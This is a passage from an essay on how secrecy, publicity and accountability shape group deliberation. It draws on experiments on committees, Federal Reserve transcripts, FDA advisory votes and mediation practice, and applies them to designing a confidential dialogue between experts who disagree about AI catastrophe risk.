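Full publicity nearly doubled the error rate when the jar was red. It reduced errors when the jar was blue, because members who refuse to change position rarely produce the two votes needed to leave the default. Chance could explain the overall difference of six points, since each of the two rates has a standard error of more than three points. It is a much less likely explanation for the differences within each colour. The experiment is therefore better evidence that an audience changes which mistakes a committee makes than that it increases the number of mistakes.

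The chat logs show how this happened. When the observer couldn't read the chat or see the votes, 91.5% of members told their partner whether they were well informed, and under 1% of those statements were lies. When the observer could see everything, only half of members said anything about this. Four in five of those claimed to be well informed, and 51% of these claims were false. Poorly informed members also became more stubborn when observed. If a partner with the opposite colour claimed to be well informed, they always voted with that partner when the chat and votes were secret, but less than half the time when the observer could see them.

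Fehrler and Hughes had expected committees to do as well with public votes as with secret ones, as long as the chat stayed private. The committees did worse because some well-informed members, about 19%, lied to their partners about the colour of their ball. The observer judged each member by their own vote, so a partner's mistake did not hurt the liars and could make them stand out.

If Ines and Martin talk in private and then each publish a new forecast under their own name, they are in the same position as the students who chatted privately and voted publicly. An employee of an AI company who knows of unpublished test results might withhold them to look prescient later. Publishing only the group's combined forecasts would weaken that incentive. But the game can't show how privacy affects people with different priors, because both members knew that a fair coin had selected the jar.

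### Pressure inside the room

Keeping a discussion secret from outsiders does not remove the pressure participants feel from one another. *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) distinguishes normative influence, where people conform because others expect them to, from informational influence, where they take other people's judgments as evidence. Anonymity should weaken normative influence without affecting informational influence.

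Deutsch and Gerard gave 101 students at New York University an easy task, which was to say which of three lines was as long as a given line. Each student answered after hearing or seeing others' answers, and on 24 of the 36 trials the others unanimously gave an answer that was plainly wrong. In the face-to-face version, three accomplices sat in the room and spoke aloud. In the anonymous version, students sat behind partitions and pressed buttons, while the experimenters faked the other answers with lights. Some students also wrote down their own judgment before they learned the others'. On average they followed the group into this many errors:

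| What the student did first | Face to face | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote nothing down | 7.08 | 5.92 |
| Wrote on a pad and erased it after each trial | not tested | 3.90 |
| Wrote on an unsigned sheet that nobody collected | 1.67 | 1.37 |
| Signed a sheet for the experimenter | 2.52 | 1.38 |

Anonymity alone removed only about a sixth of the errors. Many students did not understand that nobody could identify them, and Deutsch and Gerard think anonymity would have removed more errors if they had. Still, people judging such lines by themselves make fewer than one error on average, so much of the influence in this experiment was probably informational.

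Writing an answer down first had a far larger effect. It cut errors by about three quarters even face to face, and it is one of the easiest precautions a mediator can take. But in this experiment the students' own first judgment was nearly always right, so sticking to it counted as success. Nobody knows whether Ines's first forecast is right, and writing it down may keep her from learning from the group as well as protecting her from giving in to it. Students who wrote their first answer on an erasable pad, knowing that nobody would ever see it, were less bound by it than those who signed theirs, though they still resisted the group better than students who wrote nothing. A mediator who collects forecasts before the talks should therefore make it clear that no other participant will see them.

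Another result gives reason to worry about ending a dialogue with a joint statement. Deutsch and Gerard told some of the anonymous students that they were a team and that the five most accurate teams would win tickets to a Broadway play. The prize rewarded correct answers, yet errors rose from 5.92 to 12.47. Seven of the 15 students in these teams mentioned, without prompting, that they had felt an obligation to the others. If merely being put on a team with strangers can have this effect, three days of shared meals and work on a common draft might well produce agreement that no participant would have reached alone.

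Students also conformed more when they judged the lines from memory. Those who began with the memory trials made more errors overall (5.71 against 4.12), perhaps because yielding once made it easier to yield again. The probability of an AI catastrophe is much harder to judge than the length of a line, so it may help for a mediator to begin with narrower questions.

### Audiences with known and unknown views

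Whether people think better when they must explain themselves depends on what they know about the listener. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 participants about affirmative action, university tuition, a freeze on nuclear weapons and the death penalty. The researchers promised some participants complete confidentiality. They told the others to expect a taped conversation in which they would have to justify their opinions to another participant, and either described this person as liberal or conservative or gave no description. Half the participants wrote down their private thoughts before taking a position, and half afterwards.

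Raters scored the complexity of these thoughts from 1 to 7. A flat assertion of one side earned a 1, and recognising two competing considerations without connecting them earned a 3. The positions below, on which 7 is the most liberal, come from the people who wrote their thoughts first:

| Expected listener | Position stated | Complexity before taking a position | Complexity after taking a position |
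|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4.80 | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone with unknown views | 4.68 | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 5.49 | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 4.37 | 1.76 | 1.47 |

People who expected a liberal or conservative listener moved their stated position towards that listener's views. Those who expected a stranger with unknown views thought in more complex ways, presumably because they had to prepare for objections from any direction. The gain was modest, at half a point on a seven-point scale, and most of these people still mainly argued one side. When people had already taken a position, expecting to defend it made their thinking simpler, because they used the time to collect reasons why they were right.

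A well-known AI skeptic meeting a well-known worrier is in roughly this last situation. Both have published their positions for years, and each knows what the other thinks. A promise of confidentiality towards the outside world doesn't change that, because they still have to justify themselves to each other. The experiment suggests that removing this pressure as well would only bring them back up to the level of people who expected no listener (1.64), well below that of people who expected an unknown critic (2.05).

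*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews the wider literature and concludes that accountability encourages self-critical thinking only under fairly narrow conditions. Before they form an opinion, people must learn that they will have to explain it to an audience whose views they don't know. That audience must be well informed, interested in accuracy, entitled to ask for an explanation, and more concerned with how people reached a judgment than with which judgment they reached.

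A dialogue between experts can't meet these conditions on the main question, since everyone formed an opinion long ago, but it might on smaller questions that nobody has yet answered in public. The mediator could describe a planned test of whether AI systems deceive their operators, and ask Ines and Martin to write separately what each possible result would imply. They would write for a specialist reader whose opinion on AI risk they didn't know. Neither would have an earlier answer to defend or an easy way to tell which answer would please the reader.

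Reviewers differ on how often accountability helps. Tetlock told The Atlantic that most forms of it "do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice", but *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, a review of 266 experiments published between 1970 and 2016, lists many desirable effects on individual decisions. Part of the difference may come from what the experimenters chose to test, since a favourable result for one carefully designed kind of accountability doesn't show that the kinds people meet at work also help. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers cite some studies in which accountable people gave better-calibrated probabilities and took contrary evidence more seriously, and others in which they became defensive and put more resources into a failing course of action.

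Tetlock and Mellers also distinguish between holding forecasters accountable for their results and for their reasoning. Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 in time to be useful, so a dialogue on AI catastrophe has to rely mostly on the quality of the reasoning, but experts can learn to look rigorous without being so. Even accurate warnings can look wrong afterwards if people act on them, and Tetlock and Mellers give the example of the continuing argument over the Y2K computer bug. If governments restrain AI because of Martin's warning and no catastrophe follows, Ines may still count his warning as a false alarm.

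### The Delphi method

The Delphi method is designed to keep the useful information in a group discussion while removing the social pressure. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed it during the Cold War. A facilitator recruits a panel of experts who never meet and sends them the same questions. The experts reply with estimates and usually with reasons. The facilitator sends back a summary of the replies without names, and the experts may revise their estimates. This continues for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers stop changing, and the facilitator combines the final estimates, often by taking the median. Because the experts have no direct contact, the method depends heavily on the facilitator, who, according to OTexts' *The Delphi method*, is responsible for passing on the important information.

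*The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) is the best-known review of the controlled studies of Delphi. Delphi panels beat the pooled estimates of people who never communicated in twelve studies, lost in two and tied in two. They beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi does better than other structured procedures. The benefit may therefore come from having some structure, and anonymity may matter less than Delphi's admirers suppose.

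A count of wins doesn't show how large the improvements were. The journal's *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique* adds that there are few validation studies and that these often leave out relevant conditions. Rowe and Wright also caution that the typical laboratory version differs in important ways from the original method, so good laboratory results don't guarantee that a real panel of experts will improve.

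Delphi panels tend to converge, and this is often taken as a sign of success. It needn't be one. Suppose five panellists estimate a quantity whose true value is 95:

| | Estimates | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 40, 50, 60, 90, 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Everyone moves halfway to the median | 50, 55, 60, 75, 80 | 60 | 30 |
| The best-informed stay put and the others move | 75, 80, 85, 90, 100 | 85 | 25 |

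The range shrinks by half or more in both cases, but the median improves only if the people furthest from the truth move the most. When everyone drifts towards the middle, the group agrees more but its median is no more accurate. Delphi's record against statistical groups suggests that panels often do better than simple drift, but researchers could establish this only because they could check the estimates against known answers. There is no known answer yet for the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100, so an observer could not tell whether a panel was learning or conforming.

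The median, the usual summary, also works badly when experts fall into two camps. If four skeptics say 0.1% and four worried experts say 30%, the median is about 15%, which nobody on the panel believes. Adding one more skeptic would lower it to 0.1%, and adding one more worried expert instead would raise it to 30%. A facilitator who reports this median back to the panel is therefore mostly telling them who was invited. It would be better to show panellists all the individual forecasts, with the reasons for each, and let them ask each other anonymous questions about them.

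### Like-minded groups and mixed ones

Whether calm discussion makes people more moderate can depend on who takes part. *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) describes an experiment in which 63 Colorado citizens discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Participants from mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs met in separate groups. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues, and the conservatives more conservative. Psychologists call this group polarization, the tendency of a like-minded group to move further in the direction its members already leaned.

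*When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2010) reports that even anonymous statements of personal opinion became more extreme and more alike, so the shift can't be explained entirely by people exaggerating to impress their own side. Part of the reason is probably that most of the new arguments people hear in a like-minded group support what they already believe. In a group of six skeptics, each member knows a few reasons to dismiss the danger that the others haven't heard, and hardly anyone brings a new reason to fear it. All of them can weigh what they hear honestly and still leave more skeptical than they came.

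Confidentiality does not prevent this, and it might make things worse by keeping out the colleague who would have objected. Mediators often hold a separate preparatory meeting with each side, which would gather the same kind of group that grew more extreme in Colorado. Interviewing participants one at a time avoids the problem. The effect also complicates measurement, since opinions within each camp may converge while the camps move apart.

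Moderated discussion among people with mixed views can have the opposite effect. The political scientist James Fishkin organises discussions in which ordinary citizens with differing opinions receive balanced briefing material, talk in small groups with a trained moderator and ask experts questions. Colorado Politics (2026) reports that in one of them, support among Republican participants for forcing undocumented immigrants to return to their home countries fell from 79% to 40%.

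Mixed company may not be the only reason Fishkin's events had different results from the Colorado groups, because his events also have moderators, briefing papers and experts, and they last longer. Much of the change in opinion on immigration also seems to have come from learning facts. Many of the Republicans had worried that undocumented immigrants pay no taxes and commit crimes, and they learned that such immigrants pay significant taxes and have low crime rates. Opinions that rest on a mistaken belief of this kind can change quickly once somebody corrects it. Mixed company alone did not have this effect in the 2022 forecasting tournament, probably because the participants had already heard most of the facts about AI.

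No experiment described here randomly assigned the same people to like-minded or mixed groups and kept the moderator, briefing and length of discussion the same. The evidence still supports mixed groups over like-minded ones, but we can't use it to estimate what the moderator adds.

### A machine as mediator

A computer program can test one part of a mediator's job more cleanly than a human can, because it can treat every group the same way. Tessler and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind built such a program, which they describe in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They called it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that free and fair discussion makes political decisions legitimate.

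Members of a small group each write a private opinion on a political question. A language model turns these opinions into several draft statements for the group, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The program selects the draft with the broadest predicted support. The members then criticise it in writing and the program revises it, all without the members having to speak to each other.

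In experiments with a total of 5,734 participants, people preferred the machine's statements to those by human mediators, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. In direct comparisons, they chose the machine's statement only 56% of the time. The human mediators were ordinary participants assigned to write for their group, so this is weak evidence about how the machine would compare with a professional. Tessler and colleagues also asked people for their own positions before and after, and found that groups were less divided afterwards. They found the same in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British population.

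People can like a statement without changing their minds, so the shift in personal positions is better evidence that beliefs converged. The successful statements included dissenting views while respecting the majority, which makes it less likely that the machine simply restated what most people thought.

In a dispute such as the one between Ines and Martin, a program that looks for the text with the broadest predicted support will tend to find bland sentences like "AI could cause serious harm and deserves careful study", which both would have signed before they met. The same technique could be more useful for giving the experts something to argue about. A mediator could ask for statements that one camp would firmly accept and the other firmly reject, and use them to search for a crux, a question whose answer would change someone's view on the main dispute.

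### From students to committed experts

Most of what psychologists know about accountability comes from experiments on people with little at stake. According to a count cited in *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes*, 83% of the experiments took place in a laboratory and 73% used students. The same article partly addresses this with a study in which professional regulators and students judged a case with conflicting and incomplete information. Accountability improved the regulators' work much as it had improved students' work in earlier studies. They took more time, remembered the facts better and didn't give undue weight to whatever they had read last. They were also significantly more accurate than the students.

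Professionals with clients to please may behave differently. *Do the Right Thing* simulated an advertising meeting with real staff from several agencies and found effects of accountability that diverged considerably from the usual laboratory findings. Accountability could lead the staff to emphasise either the most accurate information or what was acceptable to the people they answered to. AI experts have training like the regulators', but those with funders, employers or a following have incentives closer to the advertising staff's.

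The students in the guessing game were probably less reluctant to look ignorant than prominent experts are, because the stakes were small. About 31% of the poorly informed students changed their vote in full view of the observer, which theory predicts they would never do, but this cost them only 0.65 Swiss francs on average. An expert who abandons a well-known position in public has far more to lose, so privacy could free experts to say more than it did the students.

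Large changes of opinion among lay citizens would lead us to expect too much change among experts. A voter who has never thought hard about deportation can learn something decisive in an afternoon. But Martin has read the skeptics' best arguments many times and has a reply to each, so he would gain much less from a good moderator and briefing paper. The experiments with students are a better guide to experts who are holding back evidence or doubts.

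## Committees that moved between closed and public meetings

The students in the Zurich guessing game had only a few francs at stake. A better test would tell senior experts, after they had argued for years in what they believed was private, that anyone would be able to read what they said. Something close to this happened at the US central bank in 1993.

### The Federal Reserve's forgotten transcripts

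The Federal Open Market Committee sets US interest rates. Its 19 members are the seven governors of the Federal Reserve in Washington and the presidents of the 12 regional Reserve Banks. They meet about eight times a year, and all of them speak, though only 12 can vote at any one time. From the 1970s, staff taped the meetings to help them write the minutes. Members believed the staff then erased the tapes. The staff did record over them, but first transcribed nearly everything members had said and kept the transcripts.

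Most members learned of these transcripts in October 1993, while Congress was pressing the chairman, Alan Greenspan, for more openness. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay and later extended the policy to future meetings. Greenspan had opposed publication, telling Congress that members needed to try out half-formed ideas and that publication would leave only "a sterile set of bland pronouncements" (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018, *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*).

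The change is a good natural experiment because it surprised most members and had nothing to do with how their discussions were going. Greenspan chaired the committee before and after it. Researchers can now read what members said both when they thought their meetings were private and when they knew they were not.

Meade and Stasavage used it to test their model of career-minded committee members. They looked at what members said, because most of the disagreement does not show up in formal votes. Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026) report in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* that 22% of the recommendations members voiced between 1970 and 2008 differed from the final decision, but only 7% of formal votes did. For 72 meetings between 1989 and 1997, Meade and Stasavage used a record of whether each member had accepted Greenspan's proposal or asked for a lower or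 higher rate. They found that members voiced less dissent once they knew that outsiders would read the transcripts, both on the current rate and on the "bias", the direction in which the committee leaned for future decisions.

Iaryczower and colleagues count a member as disagreeing if the interest rate he or she recommended differed from the chair's by at least a quarter of a percentage point. By this measure, governors disagreed 29% of the time before the change. Afterwards, their rate of disagreement fell by about ten percentage points, and the regional presidents' rate fell by about four.

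Some of that disagreement may have moved to private conversations before the meetings. Laurence Meyer, who became a governor in 1996, recalled that Greenspan used to visit each governor in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. Greenspan did not do this with the presidents. If governors raised their objections in their own offices, that could explain why dissent in the transcripts fell more among governors than among presidents. Another possible explanation is that the governors cared more about their reputations, as Iaryczower and colleagues estimate.

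### Conformity and preparation

A before-and-after comparison is weakened by the fact that the economy also changed. Members have less to argue about when inflation is low and growth is steady. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared newcomers with veterans at the same meetings. Newcomers should react more strongly to being on the record because they still have to earn the reputation that a member with 25 years in the Federal Reserve system already has. Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St. Louis Reserve Bank, had made the same point years earlier, remarking that young presidents with careers to think of and families to feed were more moderate in opposing the governors.

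Publicity could make newcomers conform, because a lone dissenter who turns out to be wrong looks foolish. It could also make them prepare better, which economists call the discipline effect. The structure of the meetings helped to separate the two effects. Members first took turns describing the state of the economy, using material they had gathered over several weeks. Then they discussed what to do about interest rates, starting with Greenspan's own proposal. Better preparation should show mainly in the first part and conformity mainly in the second.

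Hansen and colleagues analysed 26,645 statements with an algorithm that groups words that tend to occur together, treats each group as a topic, and estimates how much of each statement belongs to each topic. They also counted words, questions and numbers. The table gives the changes after 1993 as percentages of the earlier average. "Newcomers" is the additional change for a member with 20 years' less experience than a colleague. A dash means that chance could easily explain the difference.

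| | Economy, all members | Economy, newcomers | Interest rates, all members | Interest rates, newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | +10% | – | +30% | – |
| Separate statements | – | – | −16% | −34% |
| Questions | – | – | −29% | −52% |
| Numbers cited | +53% | +48% | +45% | +78% |

Members spoke less often but at greater length, asked each other fewer questions and cited more figures. The averages for all members call for some caution because staff began lightly editing the transcripts after 1993 and may have removed short interjections. This editing would not obviously affect newcomers more than veterans.

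In the prepared part of the meeting, newcomers brought in more data and covered topics that their colleagues did not. In the discussion of interest rates, they kept to a narrower range of topics and talked more like everybody else. They also became 3.5% more likely than veterans to use language typical of members who agreed with Greenspan. This last result is the most direct evidence of conformity, but it loses statistical significance if the algorithm sorts the words into 70 topics instead of 40, and Hansen and colleagues found no significant difference between newcomers and veterans when they used the original record of voiced dissent. The fall in questions is more convincing, and it is more worrying for a dialogue because asking questions is a dialogue's main purpose.

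To find the net effect, Hansen and colleagues measured influence much as a search engine ranks web pages. A member scores highly if colleagues, especially influential ones, later talk about the topics the member raised. From one meeting to the next, newcomers' influence on the committee rose by between 1% and 6% relative to veterans, depending on the measure, and their influence on Greenspan by between 2% and 12%. They conclude that newcomers' remarks were more informative after 1993, and therefore that the gain from preparation was at least as large as the loss from conformity. They don't claim that interest-rate decisions improved. Newcomers might also have scored higher just because they got better at guessing what Greenspan would want to talk about next.

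Iaryczower and colleagues tried to estimate whether publishing the transcripts improved decisions. Their model, fitted to 5,570 recommendations made over 38 years, allows members to differ in their information, their leaning towards higher or lower rates, and how much they value their reputation. They estimated that publication made the correct recommendation less likely in booms and more likely in recessions, with a gain overall. Members distorted their advice to look clever, but they also held back their habitual leanings to look unbiased, and this second effect was larger. For example, a governor who nearly always wants lower rates has to be more careful about saying so if historians can later see the pattern in the transcripts.

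This is better news for publicity than the theory of posturing predicts, though it depends on what the audience rewards. Economists, bankers and journalists can see within a year or two whether a member misjudged inflation, and they think less of a member who always gives the same advice. Forecasts of AI catastrophe get no such check, and many of Ines's readers follow her because she always gives the same advice. The regional presidents may be a closer comparison, since each has a home audience. Their recommendations began to follow unemployment in their own districts once their words were going to be public, a pattern that was absent while they thought the meetings were secret. Presidents usually want higher rates than the chair does, but high unemployment at home removes their reason to ask for them. In the model's estimates, a typical president's chance of disagreeing with the chair was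 29% when local unemployment was three points below the national rate, and zero when it was a little over three points above.

Gardner and Woolley (2017), in *Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations*, studied transcripts from 1978 to 2007 and found that the committee's leadership, rather than publication, had the greatest effect on how members deliberated. Dissent has also risen and fallen under the same publication rule. Lacker (2024) notes that formal dissents by governors virtually disappeared in the late 1990s, while dissents by the presidents became frequent again during and after the recession of 2007–2009. For a dialogue on AI, this suggests that the choice of mediator may matter more than the wording of the confidentiality promise, although a mediator has none of a central bank chair's power over the outcome.

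### Votes that nobody else can see yet

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) made a much smaller change, to how its advisory committees vote. These committees of outside experts advise it on difficult applications for new drugs and medical devices, and they discuss and vote in public. Until 2007 the members voted aloud, one after another, and gave their reasons as they voted. Since August 2007 they have all pressed buttons at the same time, and they explain their votes only after the chair has announced the result. The reform hid the votes for a few moments, but Urfalino and Costa (2010) stress in *Public and Oral Voting in FDAs' Advisory Committees* that they stayed public.

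The agency was worried about herding, in which people ignore what they know and copy those who went before them. Herding can be rational. Suppose each expert's own reading of the evidence is right 70% of the time, and the first two experts both vote to approve a drug. The third thinks the drug is unsafe. Two readings now favour approval and one opposes it, so the chance that approval is correct is still 70%, and the third expert should vote yes. The fourth then hears three votes in favour, but only the first two contain any information. Later experts could reason the same way, so a panel of twelve could vote unanimously on the basis of two people's readings of the evidence.

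Newham and Midjord (2019), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, estimated how often panelists follow earlier votes by comparing votes before and after the reform. About half of the experts were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way. They usually had no reason to, so 9% of the votes cast in sequence were herd votes, or roughly one vote on a panel of eleven. These were specialists voting on the record about the safety of medicines, so expertise and a serious subject are not enough to stop people from following each other.

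*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, which covers 563 meetings between 1999 and 2016, gives evidence that the reform changed the discussion as well as the vote. The share of questions that ended in a unanimous vote fell from 45% to 26%, or to 32% after adjusting for differences in products, questions and committee membership. A little over half of the adjusted fall was associated with members discussing a wider variety of subjects before they voted. Members also put more of their questions to each other, and the quieter ones spoke more. This is probably because members who must all vote at the same moment have to find out beforehand what their colleagues know, whereas a member who expects to hear several colleagues vote and explain themselves first can take a less active part in the discussion.

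The advice may also have improved. Of the drugs that the committees recommended and the agency approved, 8.6% of those from before the reform later left the market for reasons of safety or effectiveness, compared with 3.4% of those from after it. Only 11 drugs left the market in total, too few to rule out chance. The evidence from safety warnings is stronger. Among drugs that reached the market without the agency's most serious warning, 14 of the 43 from before the reform later received one, compared with 6 of the 68 from after it, and the difference remains when the analysis allows for the shorter time that newer drugs have been on sale. These differences did not come from the committees turning down more drugs. But the reform may not be the cause, because every committee switched on the same day, which leaves no comparison group, and the agency was tightening its rules on conflicts of interest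 in the same period.

Simultaneous voting doesn't remove every effect of speaking order. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior*, a study of one FDA panel on heart devices, found that members whose seats made them speak later were more often in the losing minority, under both sequential and simultaneous voting. Simple herding would produce the opposite, since late voters who copy their colleagues should end up in the majority. One explanation is that early speakers persuade others, while those who speak last have nobody left to persuade.

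Discussion still seems worth having. *Innovation Adoption by Committee* (Canen and Iaryczower, 2024) estimates that deliberation makes the FDA committees' decisions significantly more accurate. The aim is therefore to let experts share their evidence for as long as they like without seeing each other's verdicts. In a dialogue on AI, the mediator could announce on the first morning that everyone will write down a new forecast at the same moment on the last afternoon, and could change the speaking order every session. Both measures are free and work whether or not the meeting is confidential.

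### Parliaments and lobbyists

Politicians often lack the shared goal that central bankers and drug reviewers mostly have, which makes them a useful comparison for a dispute between entrenched camps. In the 2004 book *Deliberative Politics in Action*, Jürg Steiner and colleagues scored parliamentary speeches on a scale they called the Discourse Quality Index. Coders recorded how fully speakers justified their demands, whether they appealed to the common good or to one group's interests, how respectfully they treated other groups and their counterarguments, and whether they proposed a compromise. Speakers were more respectful in closed committee meetings but justified their demands more fully in public debates.

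The Federal Reserve made roughly the reverse of this trade, since its members came better prepared but had less give and take. The parliamentary comparison is weaker evidence because committees and full chambers do different jobs. A committee is still working on the text of a law, so its members have some reason to listen to an opponent who might help improve it. By the time a bill reaches the full chamber, the parties have usually decided how to vote, and speakers are explaining themselves to voters. Speakers there might be just as rude in a closed session.

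Daniel Naurin's 2007 book *Deliberation Behind Closed Doors* questions the claimed benefits of both closed and public discussion. Supporters of publicity often argue that it civilises politics because people can't simply demand money for themselves in public. This theory predicts that lobbyists will argue selfishly in private and appeal to the public interest when outsiders can read what they write. Naurin tested it on business lobbyists in Brussels and Stockholm, using interviews and the lobbyists' letters to officials. He found that they already appealed to the public interest in private, so publicity could do little to civilise their arguments. They presumably avoided selfish arguments because officials have little use for being told that a rule would hurt a company's profits.

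A reasonable tone in a closed meeting does not show that participants are willing or able to change their minds. A lobbyist can write a fair and well-argued letter without being free to change position, because the client chose the position beforehand. The same may be true of a participant in a dialogue on AI who works for a company or a campaign. A mediator who wants participants' beliefs to change, and not only their tone, should invite people who could change their opinions without losing their jobs.

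### The case against secrecy, and how much a partial record helps

Newcomers at the Federal Reserve prepared carefully because people outside the room would one day judge their work. Without a record, some of that preparation will probably stop. A well-known expert can spend three days of confidential talks repeating arguments that he or she has used for years, and only the other participants, who have promised not to discuss it, will notice.

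Secrecy also leaves outsiders unable to check a group's conclusion. Suppose skeptics and worried experts meet privately, then announce that they now agree on a 5% risk. A minister can't tell whether the skeptics saw alarming test results, the worried experts gave up a bad argument, or everyone settled on 5% because they were tired and it sounded moderate. These explanations would justify different policies. Pitseys's defence of publicity is stronger for a parliament, whose laws bind everyone, than for eight experts without that power. But it applies to the experts too if they want governments to act on what they say.

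Secrecy doesn't have to be total, since a committee can publish its full record late. Delay evidently preserves the incentive to prepare, but it doesn't remove the pressure to conform. The Federal Reserve published its transcripts after five years, and every effect described above, including the drop in questions, appeared despite the delay. None of these studies compares a short delay with a long one. Five years is also a very long time in AI. A transcript from late 2026 would appear in late 2031, too late to help with most of the decisions it covered, though readers could then check its predictions about 2030.

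Another option is to publish conclusions and reasons without names. Outsiders can then examine the argument, which addresses much of the minister's difficulty, and no individual has to defend a concession in public. But members have less reason to prepare, because readers can't tell what each of them contributed. At the Federal Reserve, the members with the most to prove individually made the greatest effort.

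The Bank of England found a more promising compromise. Members of its rate-setting committee discuss freely on the first day of a meeting and read out prepared statements of their positions on the second. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day after eight years and none of the first. Hansen and colleagues approve because members have already done their thinking when they read out their statements, so publication can improve the statements without stifling that thinking.

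A dialogue on AI could copy this. Each participant would write a signed paper for publication on the evidence about a narrow question, such as how often AI agents deceive the people supervising them. Participants would discuss the papers privately, and the group would publish its conclusions and reasons without attributing them to individuals. The papers should not include anyone's overall probability of catastrophe, because signing a new number would give participants another position to defend.

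The two cases also differ in direction, because the Federal Reserve's committee went from closed to open meetings, while a dialogue on AI would take people from public debate into private discussion. Before 1993, committee members who thought they were speaking in private had little on record about those discussions to live down. Martin and Ines already have long public records, so they could gain less from privacy than the central bankers lost by giving it up.

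### What speech and votes leave out

These studies all use transcripts, letters or votes, and none measures what anyone believed. Careful reading of transcripts can still recover a lot. *How Monetary Policy Is Made* (Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues, 2025) uses them to trace the sources of disagreement in Federal Reserve meetings from 1966 to 1990. UT Austin's summary of the research, *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025), reports that members had wide and lasting differences even though the committee appeared united. Many members who seemed more tolerant of inflation than their colleagues instead had a different belief about how many jobs would be lost in bringing it down. The same confusion could arise over AI, where someone who opposes a pause may be indifferent to the risk or may just think that a pause would not reduce it.

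Even so, Howes and colleagues had to infer those beliefs from what members chose to say. If a newcomer argued with Greenspan in 1992 and agreed with him in 1995, Greenspan may have persuaded him, or the newcomer may have kept his continuing disagreement to himself. The transcript would look the same in either case. Nobody collected members' private answers before and after each meeting, which is the only evidence that could distinguish the two.

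The FDA committees' votes are just as ambiguous. Unanimous votes became much less common when the experts could no longer see each other vote, but that doesn't mean they had agreed more before. If Newham and Midjord are right that nearly a tenth of the earlier votes went against the voter's own judgment, many of the unanimous panels included members who privately disagreed.

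## Mediated policy disputes and unofficial diplomacy

Most of a policy mediator's influence comes from preparation, because a mediator has no vote and can't order anyone to stay in the room. The chair of the Federal Reserve, by contrast, can steer a discussion and then put a proposal to the vote. Weeks before opponents first meet each other, a good mediator already knows what each of them wants and fears.

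### How a policy mediator works

The mediator first interviews each possible participant alone, asking what they think the dispute is about, what would make the talks a waste of their time, and who else would have to be there. The mediator may also need to reassure them. Staff at the Public Conversations Project, a Massachusetts organisation that runs dialogues between opponents, often had to convince people that a dialogue was not a stealthy attempt to change their positions, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tough talk turns to trust*. If the interviews show that talks would do more harm than good, the mediator should say so and stop.

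Choosing participants involves a trade-off between influence and openness. Leaders can carry what they learn back to a whole camp, but they have the most to lose by changing their minds. Junior researchers may think more freely, but their colleagues have less reason to care what they conclude. The mediator also has to decide how far from the middle to recruit, because a conversation between two moderates would reveal nothing about the main dispute.

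The participants and the mediator then agree on ground rules before they discuss anything of substance. The rules cover whether people speak for themselves or for their organisations, what they may repeat outside, who answers if a journalist calls, and what happens if somebody leaks. It helps if participants write the rules themselves, because they will find it harder to complain about them later.

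Mediators usually control the early sessions most tightly, giving everyone equal time and forbidding interruptions. Many begin by asking participants how they came to care about the issue, since opponents who have only met on panels know each other's slogans but little else. Mediators relax the rules as participants learn to manage without them.

Between joint sessions, the mediator may meet each side separately, in a meeting called a caucus. There, a participant can admit that an argument is weak, or that they could accept a proposal they have just attacked. The mediator passes on only what that participant allows. Meeting people one at a time avoids the group polarization that appeared in Colorado.

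If the talks are meant to produce a document, the mediator may write a single text, a draft that belongs to neither side. The mediator asks each side what is wrong with it, revises it, and asks again. Neither side has to accept or reject the draft until the mediator can't improve it further. American mediators used this method with Egypt and Israel at Camp David in 1978 and went through 23 drafts in 13 days. The method works well for enemies because they can criticise a draft without conceding anything.

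The method works less well for beliefs. A draft about land and troops can give one side more land and the other more troops. If Ines and Martin cut everything either of them objects to from a paragraph about extinction, it will probably end up saying very little. The method would be more useful for describing their disagreement. Each could correct the account of their own view until they were willing to sign it, and both would check the list of findings that would shift their views.

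The last step is to agree on what to make public. Under the strictest rule, nothing is published unless everyone consents, which gives each participant a veto over the account of what happened.

### Six leaders in Boston

On 30 December 1994, a gunman attacked two clinics that provided abortions in Brookline, next to Boston. He killed two receptionists and wounded five others. The governor of Massachusetts and Boston's Catholic cardinal both called for talks between the two sides of the abortion dispute. Laura Chasin, a former family therapist who had founded the Public Conversations Project, had been running dialogues on abortion among less prominent women since 1990. She and Susan Podziba, a public policy mediator, spent months consulting community leaders, and in July 1995 the project invited six women to meet four times in secret.

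Three participants were pro-choice and three were pro-life, terms that most of them eventually accepted. Nicki Nichols Gamble ran the Planned Parenthood League of Massachusetts, whose receptionist was one of the two victims. Melissa Kogut led the state branch of an abortion rights organisation, and Anne Fowler was an Episcopal priest. The pro-life participants were Frances Hogan, a lawyer who headed a pro-life women's group; Madeline McComish, president of Massachusetts Citizens for Life; and Barbara Thorp, who directed the pro-life office of the Archdiocese of Boston.

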